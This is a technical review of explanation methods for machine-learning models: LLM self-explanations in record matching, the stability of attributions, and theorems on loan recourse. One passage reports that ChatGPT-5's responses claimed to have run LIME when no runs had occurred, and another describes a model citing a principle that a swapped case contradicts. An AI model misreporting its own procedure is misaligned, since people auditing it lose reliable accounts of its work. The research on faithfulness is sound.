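CERTA offers a counterfactual only after running the model on the altered records and confirming that the answer has flipped. All its counterfactuals therefore worked, which partly decided the result for counterfactuals in advance. A self-explanation is an unchecked guess, but checking it takes only one more run. Discarding the failures would still leave a working counterfactual for most pairs, at least at the level of fields.

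Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are unreliable for language models in general. A model may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the input. For example, models may still predict a sentiment from text with no sentiment words left in it. Deletion also produces unnatural text, which can cause refusals and other odd outputs. *LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes some of LIME's instability to the broken sentences that LIME creates, and uses fluent alternatives instead.

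The objection is weaker for record matching, because databases often have empty fields. The computed explanations also did well with the same models, so the models' answers must have depended on the records. But LEMON and CERTA compute their scores by altering records, much as the test does. If a model reacts strangely to a missing field, these methods will detect that reaction and do better on the test as a result.

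The attributions and counterfactuals in the self-explanations were often inconsistent with each other. Teofili and colleagues calculated the share of total attribution that went to the features the counterfactual changed. It averaged between 6% and 78% for fields, depending on the model and prompt, and between 3% and 25% for words. A response could therefore attribute the answer mostly to some words but change others to reverse it. That isn't strictly a contradiction, since deleting "D850" and replacing it with "D750" are different changes, but the computed explanations were more consistent.

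Scores for fields and scores for words were often almost unrelated too. Even for the computed explanations, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.14 to 0.39. This may be partly because the researchers averaged the scores of the words in each field. A long product title with one decisive model number gets a low average because its other words have low scores.

### Where the numbers come from

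The researchers also asked each model, in 20 conversations, how it had produced its scores. Most of ChatGPT-5's responses stated that it had run LIME and gave the formula. LIME requires running the model many times, which had not happened, and several responses described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude's responses stated that it had not run LIME and described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to fields that differ and negative scores to fields that agree. Llama's responses gave different procedures for different records.

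Teofili and colleagues conclude that the models' inability to carry out a proper procedure is a root cause of the unreliable scores. This goes beyond their evidence, because a model might output useful scores without running LIME, and its description of its own procedure is another self-explanation that could be wrong.

There is also evidence that self-explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected answers and written explanations from 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. They then used five other models to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

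(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the result is 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

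These results are compatible with those on record matching, where most of the stated counterfactuals for fields worked but many did not. Self-explanations may also improve with model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that each doubling of a model's size is associated with its counterfactuals reversing its own predictions 12 percentage points more often. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

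### Using self-explanations as a shortlist

Computed explanations take many model runs because each altered record requires another run. For two records of 37 words each, leaving out one word at a time takes 75 runs, including one on the original pair. Methods that also try combinations of words can need many more.

Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid called Ellmer, which uses self-explanations to decide what to test:

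1. Get a self-explanation from each of the three prompts, and take the k highest-scored features from each. For words, k is 5. For fields, it is half the total.
2. Keep the k features that appear most often. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, make the list longer.
3. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN, but alter only the features on the list.

With CERTA, the hybrid's faithfulness differed from the full method's by only 0.01 on average, and every counterfactual still worked. Across all the methods, the full versions had a small but statistically significant advantage. The paper's results show a 10- to 100-fold saving in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, although its abstract gives only "up to an order of magnitude".

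This can work even when the self-explanations rank features badly, because the list only has to include the important features, and the later runs determine their scores. But a feature that is not on the list never gets a score. Suppose a model tends to match records from the same seller, but its self-explanations never mention the seller. Ellmer might not test that field, and would then miss the kind of shortcut an auditor most needs to find.

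### When a text is reworded

Testing stability in the usual sense means making a small change to the text itself. "Small" is harder to define for words than for pixels, because one can make a pixel 1% lighter but can't change a word by 1%. For a text d and its altered version d′, Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, require that

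f(d′) = f(d)

Sim(d, d′) ≥ δ

number of words replaced ≤ ε · |d|

Here f is the predicted class, Sim measures similarity in meaning, δ is a threshold and |d| is the number of words in the text. The first condition lets the model's confidence fall as long as the class stays the same. The second depends on an imperfect measure of meaning. In a description of a rash, a search replaced "knees" with "hips", which satisfied all the conditions but changed the symptom.

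Rewriting a whole sentence raises the same problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) checks its paraphrases with an automatic similarity score. They averaged 0.93, above a common threshold of 0.80. Human raters also scored how well the paraphrases preserved the original task, and the average was 76 out of 100.

Changing one word of the input can alter an explanation. When Burger and Walter changed "really sick" to "truly sick" in a patient's description of symptoms, the similarity between LIME's explanations before and after was 49%. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap (RBO), set to give half the weight to the top-ranked word. Swapping the top two words is enough to lower this measure to about 50%, so the rest of the explanation may have changed very little.

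Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, show how much the choice of similarity measure matters. They searched for word replacements that would make two LIME explanations less similar than a set threshold. The table shows how often they succeeded on symptom descriptions with a threshold of 50%, before and after they gave credit for synonyms.

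| Similarity measure | Ordinary version | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, half the weight on the top word | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, weight spread more evenly | 8% | 0% |

The Jaccard index is the share of words in either explanation that appear in both. If "vomit" becomes "puked", the old word can't appear in the new explanation, so the index falls even if LIME gives both words the same score. Most of the apparent instability under this measure disappeared once synonyms counted as similar. Burger and colleagues attribute the high figures for Kendall's distance mainly to LIME's own sampling noise.

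The 24% figure is more informative because similarity can fall below 50% only if the top word, which carries half the weight, changes. The search therefore changed the top word in about a quarter of the texts. In Burger and Walter's test on 20 symptom descriptions, a more thorough search raised the success rate from 22% to 50%.

Ordinary rewording seems to have much less effect. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited news items and film reviews at random and scored each word by occlusion. They compared two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, with four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back, changed the highest-scoring word in 2% to 3% of cases in both groups. As with photographs, a deliberate search finds far more instability than random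 changes do, though these studies also used different attribution methods.

Deleting random words changed the top word in 83% of cases for the older classifiers and 20% for the language models. Deletion can alter the meaning or remove the top word itself, so many of these changes may be correct. The language models' lower rate may also be partly an artefact of how Zhang and colleagues break ties, which is to choose the leftmost word. A very confident model may give the same probability whichever word is missing, so all the scores tie and the first word is chosen both before and after the edit.

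Results can be worse for longer texts. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method that finds the turns in a conversation that led to a safety failure. The method's F1 was 64%, compared with 36% for the model's own attribution. In a separate test, paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the method's F1 from 62% to 47%.

Repetition is another difficulty in long prompts. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, warn that rewording an earlier instruction can shift the attribution scores without changing the output. Their method, RISE, scores each passage by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known, so an extra paraphrase of an instruction adds nothing. But if an instruction appears twice in identical words, both copies score zero, even if the output depends entirely on that instruction.

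### Changing the model's internal activations

Researchers who have access to a model's internals can also change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps between a prompt and a response. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the graphs to form hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested them by altering its internal features. The graphs are incomplete because the researchers prune them to the parts that contribute most, and *Circuit Tracing Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* lists missing attention circuits as a limitation. Internal findings can also depend on wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that the components it identifies before and after a paraphrase overlap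 by at least 45%, so they can still change considerably. But in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the average effect of switching off a feature fell only slightly with new content words, from 0.89 to 0.79 on the model's output scale. Such interventions can support causal claims about the model. If suppressing a feature that represents "D850" changed the answer from "no" to "yes", we would know that the feature affected the answer, but not whether the two records describe the same camera.

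## A refused loan and the limits on stable advice

Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what to change. An applicant can treat an attribution as advice by raising the features with positive scores and lowering those with negative ones. It seems reasonable to require that following this advice should lead to approval, and that nearly identical applicants should get nearly identical advice. But Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no attribution method can meet both requirements.

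### A bank that refuses medium-sized loans

Suppose a bank approves loans of up to $10,000 and secured loans of at least $30,000, but nothing in between. Let x be the requested amount minus $20,000, in units of $10,000. The bank's model is f(x) = |x| − 1, and the bank approves a request if f(x) ≥ 0, which means |x| ≥ 1. Applicants can change their request by at most $10,000, which changes x by at most 1.

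The attribution φ(x) is a single number here. A negative score means "ask for less" and a positive one means "ask for more". Fokkema and colleagues call a method recourse sensitive if its advice points towards an approved request within reach whenever there is one. The size of the score doesn't matter, but a refused applicant who has an option must not get a score of 0, because that would be no advice at all. The proof takes four steps:

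1. If x is between −1 and 0, the applicant can reach −1 but not 1, so φ(x) must be negative.
2. If x is between 0 and 1, the applicant can reach 1 but not −1, so φ(x) must be positive.
3. At x = 0 the applicant can reach both, so φ(0) can have either sign but cannot be 0.
4. If φ were continuous, φ(0) could not be positive, because the scores just to the left are negative. It could not be negative either, because the scores just to the right are positive. It would have to be 0, which step 3 rules out.

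The score therefore has to jump at $20,000, however one calculates it. The table shows the results of some methods near this point. Integrated gradients uses a baseline of $20,000, and SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of $1,000.

| Method | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | Undefined | 1 |
| Step to the nearest approved request | −0.9 | −1 or 1 | 0.9 |
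| SmoothGrad | −0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The gradient and the nearest step give correct advice on both sides of $20,000 but change abruptly at that point, much as the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) does where x₁ = x₂. SmoothGrad is continuous and fails only at exactly $20,000, where the applicant has two options and it recommends neither. Integrated gradients are also continuous, but they give a positive score on both sides, so half of the refused applicants would ask for a larger loan when only a smaller one could be approved.

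Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in an automated check of profile photographs. Their model accepts a picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background, but each of the methods they tried, including LIME and SHAP, gave every pixel the same score. Changing every pixel by the same amount would leave the contrast unchanged, so the picture would still be rejected.

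### What the theorem depends on

For any limit on how far people can move, the theorem guarantees only that at least one continuous model causes the conflict. In the loan example, the conflict disappears if applicants can change their request by only $9,000. Those between $19,000 and $21,000 then have no options, so their score can be anything, and φ(x) = x is both continuous and correct. The conflict also disappears if applicants can change their request by $20,000, because everyone could then ask for a small loan. Any limit from $10,000 up to just under $20,000 produces the conflict. Adding features doesn't help in general, because the same conflict can occur along a line through a space with many dimensions.

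Fokkema and colleagues argue that a jump at a single amount affects more than the few people at that amount, because everyone near the jump is close to someone with very different advice. In extreme cases, this could be true of every user. Still, it is hard to see who is harmed in the loan example, since the applicants at $19,900 and $20,100 get opposite advice that is correct for each of them. If a bank has to choose, Fokkema and colleagues think it should put working advice ahead of stable advice.

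The bank can also avoid the choice by listing every option, which drops the proof's requirement that each person get a single direction. If applicants can change their request by $12,000, those between $18,000 and $22,000 would see both options. The list would still change at those two amounts, but only by gaining or losing an option, so nobody's advice would suddenly reverse.

Another solution is to restrict the model so that the approved region is convex, meaning that everyone on a straight line between two approved applicants is also approved. Each refused applicant then has exactly one nearest approved point, and this point never moves further than the applicant does, so the advice is stable. Any linear scoring rule meets this condition, but few flexible models do.

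A third possibility is to describe the decision with different features. The bank's rule is linear in the distance from $20,000, so "move further from $20,000" is stable advice for everyone, though the applicant at $19,000 would still have to work out whether to move up or down.

The loan model's output is continuous, so a sudden change in the prediction doesn't cause the conflict. Sengupta and colleagues, who proposed the Explanation Reliability Index, separately prove that where a model's output does jump, an explanation that is faithful to the model nearby cannot also be stable.

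### The same score for opposite behaviour

Integrated gradients gave bad advice in the loan example even far from the jump. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this is a general weakness of methods that combine completeness (scores that add up to the output's difference from its baseline average) with linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together the two properties imply that in such a model

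φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of fᵢ over the baseline)

Interventional SHAP has both properties, as do integrated gradients under mild smoothness conditions, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME do not have both. The formula compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline and does not include the slope at the input.

Suppose three models use only an applicant's income, x, scaled so that the baseline income is 0 and this applicant's is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises to 1.5 at x = ½ and then falls by 1 per unit of x. Model C equals 1 − x up to x = ½ and x after that.

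| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A slightly higher income helps the applicant under A and hurts them under B, but the scores are the same. C behaves exactly like A near the applicant, yet its score is 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives further examples in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0.

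Anyone who sees only the score of 1 has to treat A and B alike. If they recommend a higher income with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, just as they do for someone who tosses a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any two kinds of behaviour near the input:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. "No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst case, and does not imply that SHAP gives bad advice to half of all real applicants. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions, but SHAP satisfies both conditions, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from the scores.

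It also requires a class of models flexible enough to include both A and B, such as neural networks, and a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest. If the user already knows the model is linear, they can get the exact slope by dividing the score by the distance from the baseline.

### How often the scores mislead

To go beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. Their proof also needs the baseline to have a mean of 0, which they leave out of the statement. Without that condition, the error rate can be much lower. With n = 2 and a single baseline point at 0.9, for example, the sign is wrong less than 1% of the time. The score then reflects the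 average slope over a short distance, so a baseline close to the applicant can make it much more useful for local advice.

They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each feature, they checked whether a higher score meant that raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

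This test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because the sign of its scores depends on whether a feature is above or below its average. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline might have improved SHAP's results, as it did in the loan simulations by Ragodos and colleagues. The theorem is stronger than the experiments here because it covers every rule for turning the score into advice, including this division.

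Later work has tried to relax the conditions or define them more carefully. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive. It keeps linearity and builds attributions from very simple functions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation's informativeness depends on what the user already knows about the model. Gradients are informative if the user knows the model is a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients, but not if it could be any polynomial.

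*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns retrained models instead of changed inputs. If two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce one that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. The paper proves this in the proof checker Lean. It proposes averaging the scores over many models, which treats the two features equally but no longer shows which matters more.

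### Running the model again

The bank can tell models A and B apart by running the model once more with a slightly higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can answer such questions as reliably as one likes by running the model repeatedly, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and an engineer wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01. Five runs at steps of 0.01 are enough, because if the output changes by 0.01 anywhere in that range, at least one run will show a change of 0.005 or more.

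The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting the change. By comparison, their SHAP calculations for tables used up to 50,000 combinations of 100 background rows and 500 sets of features. A more serious difficulty is that engineers rarely know a useful limit on how fast a network's output can change.

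The realistic changes a loan applicant could make may be few enough to check them all. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) does this by listing the changes a person could make and testing which lead to approval. One experiment uses a logistic regression trained on HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. Among the refused applicants who would receive an explanation highlighting individual features, 41.0% could get approval by changing one feature. Another 36.8% would have to change several at once, and 22.2% could not get approval at all. Even a perfect ranking of single features would therefore not give most of these applicants a change that works on its own.

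### A pay rise that also increases savings

Changing one entry and rerunning the model leaves all the other entries as they were. A real change may affect several of them. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves the loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000

The applicant's total is $200,000. If only one entry changes, the applicant needs either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary. A pay rise of $10,000 then also adds $3,000 to savings, and the total rises by $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, which is exactly enough.

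Neither impossibility theorem applies here, because the rule is linear and its gradient is 1 for salary and 5 for savings everywhere. The gradient is stable and describes the rule exactly, but it understates the benefit of a pay rise. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total once savings have adjusted.

Karimi and colleagues therefore treat each action as an intervention on the person's circumstances. They search for the cheapest set of actions that leads to approval after all the consequences have followed:

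minimise cost(A), subject to the model approving the applicant after do(A)

They compared the causal method with ordinary counterfactual advice for 50 refused applicants in a German credit dataset. The ordinary advice required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. One 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years under the ordinary advice, but only one year under the causal method if he also asked for a loan $800 smaller.

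These savings depend on the causal diagram, the equations that Karimi and colleagues fitted by linear regression, and how they measured effort. They also assumed no hidden common causes. If any exist, such as product need in the subscription business, the predicted consequences may be wrong, and the applicant may make all the recommended changes and still not get the loan.

### Getting the loan and being able to repay it

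Karimi and colleagues also mention that the applicant could raise the bank balance by borrowing from family. That might secure the loan, but the added debt may make repayment harder. Their method looks for the easiest way to change the bank's decision, and its formula does not include the applicant's ability to repay.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, replace the condition. Let Y = 1 mean that the person would repay. For a person with features x, the method looks for the cheapest action A that satisfies

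P(Y = 1 | do(A), x) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The method recommends only actions on causes of Y, because changing anything else cannot improve the outcome.

Improvement also makes approval likely if the bank's predictions stay accurate. Let η be the probability of approval after the action and t the bank's threshold. The average predicted chance of repayment is then at least γ. Approved applicants have a prediction of at most 1 and the others of at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and therefore

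η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% get approval.

König and colleagues tested this on four simulated datasets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from degrees, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Counterfactual advice and Karimi and colleagues' method both recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits. The applicants got the job offers without becoming better programmers. ICR recommended a degree or more experience, which improved their skills but took much more effort. ICR also required causal knowledge that few employers or banks have, and the experiments assumed that this knowledge was correct.

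Advice that really improves applicants' chances of repaying can still lead a bank to make more mistakes. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, point out that the easiest successful change usually moves a person just across the decision boundary, where the outcome is most uncertain. If a bank approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance, about 10 of the refusals are mistakes. If those applicants follow the advice and their chances really rise to 50%, about 50 of the approvals are mistakes. If they change only what the bank sees and their chances stay at 10%, about 90 of the approvals are mistakes.

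The comparison includes errors but not the benefit of improvement. In the second case, about 40 more people can repay a loan than before. The number of defaults also depends on the threshold. If a bank required a 90% chance of repayment, only about 10 of 100 people who had truly reached that threshold would default. The third case is still bad for both the bank and the applicants, and advice aimed only at approval is likely to produce it.

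### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because it is popular. If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, the activity stops being a sign of skill, and a retrained model will give it less weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, using several simulations, including one based on real college admissions data. They retrained each model on a mixture of old applicants and people who had followed its advice. In the admissions case, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for those who had followed counterfactual advice or causal advice aimed only at approval. The acceptance rates for ICR did not change. The researchers deliberately made it easier to act on effects than on causes, so the gap may be smaller where cheating is hard.

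Acting on a cause does not always protect applicants. In another example from the same paper, 55% of people with a degree are qualified, and the employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. The people it refuses have no degree and tend to lack an unrecorded quality, autonomy. If they all get degrees, only about 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%, and the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree. The advice helped some of the applicants, but the existing degree holders, whom the employer used to accept, are now refused.

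Some applicants would rather challenge a decision than change their circumstances to get a different one. If a model refuses someone because of their country of origin, advice about how to improve could leave out that reason. The 2022 paper on ICR therefore recommends also showing such applicants explanations of the model itself, for example that a different country of origin would have changed the prediction. Applicants can't change their country of origin, but the explanation may give them grounds for an appeal.
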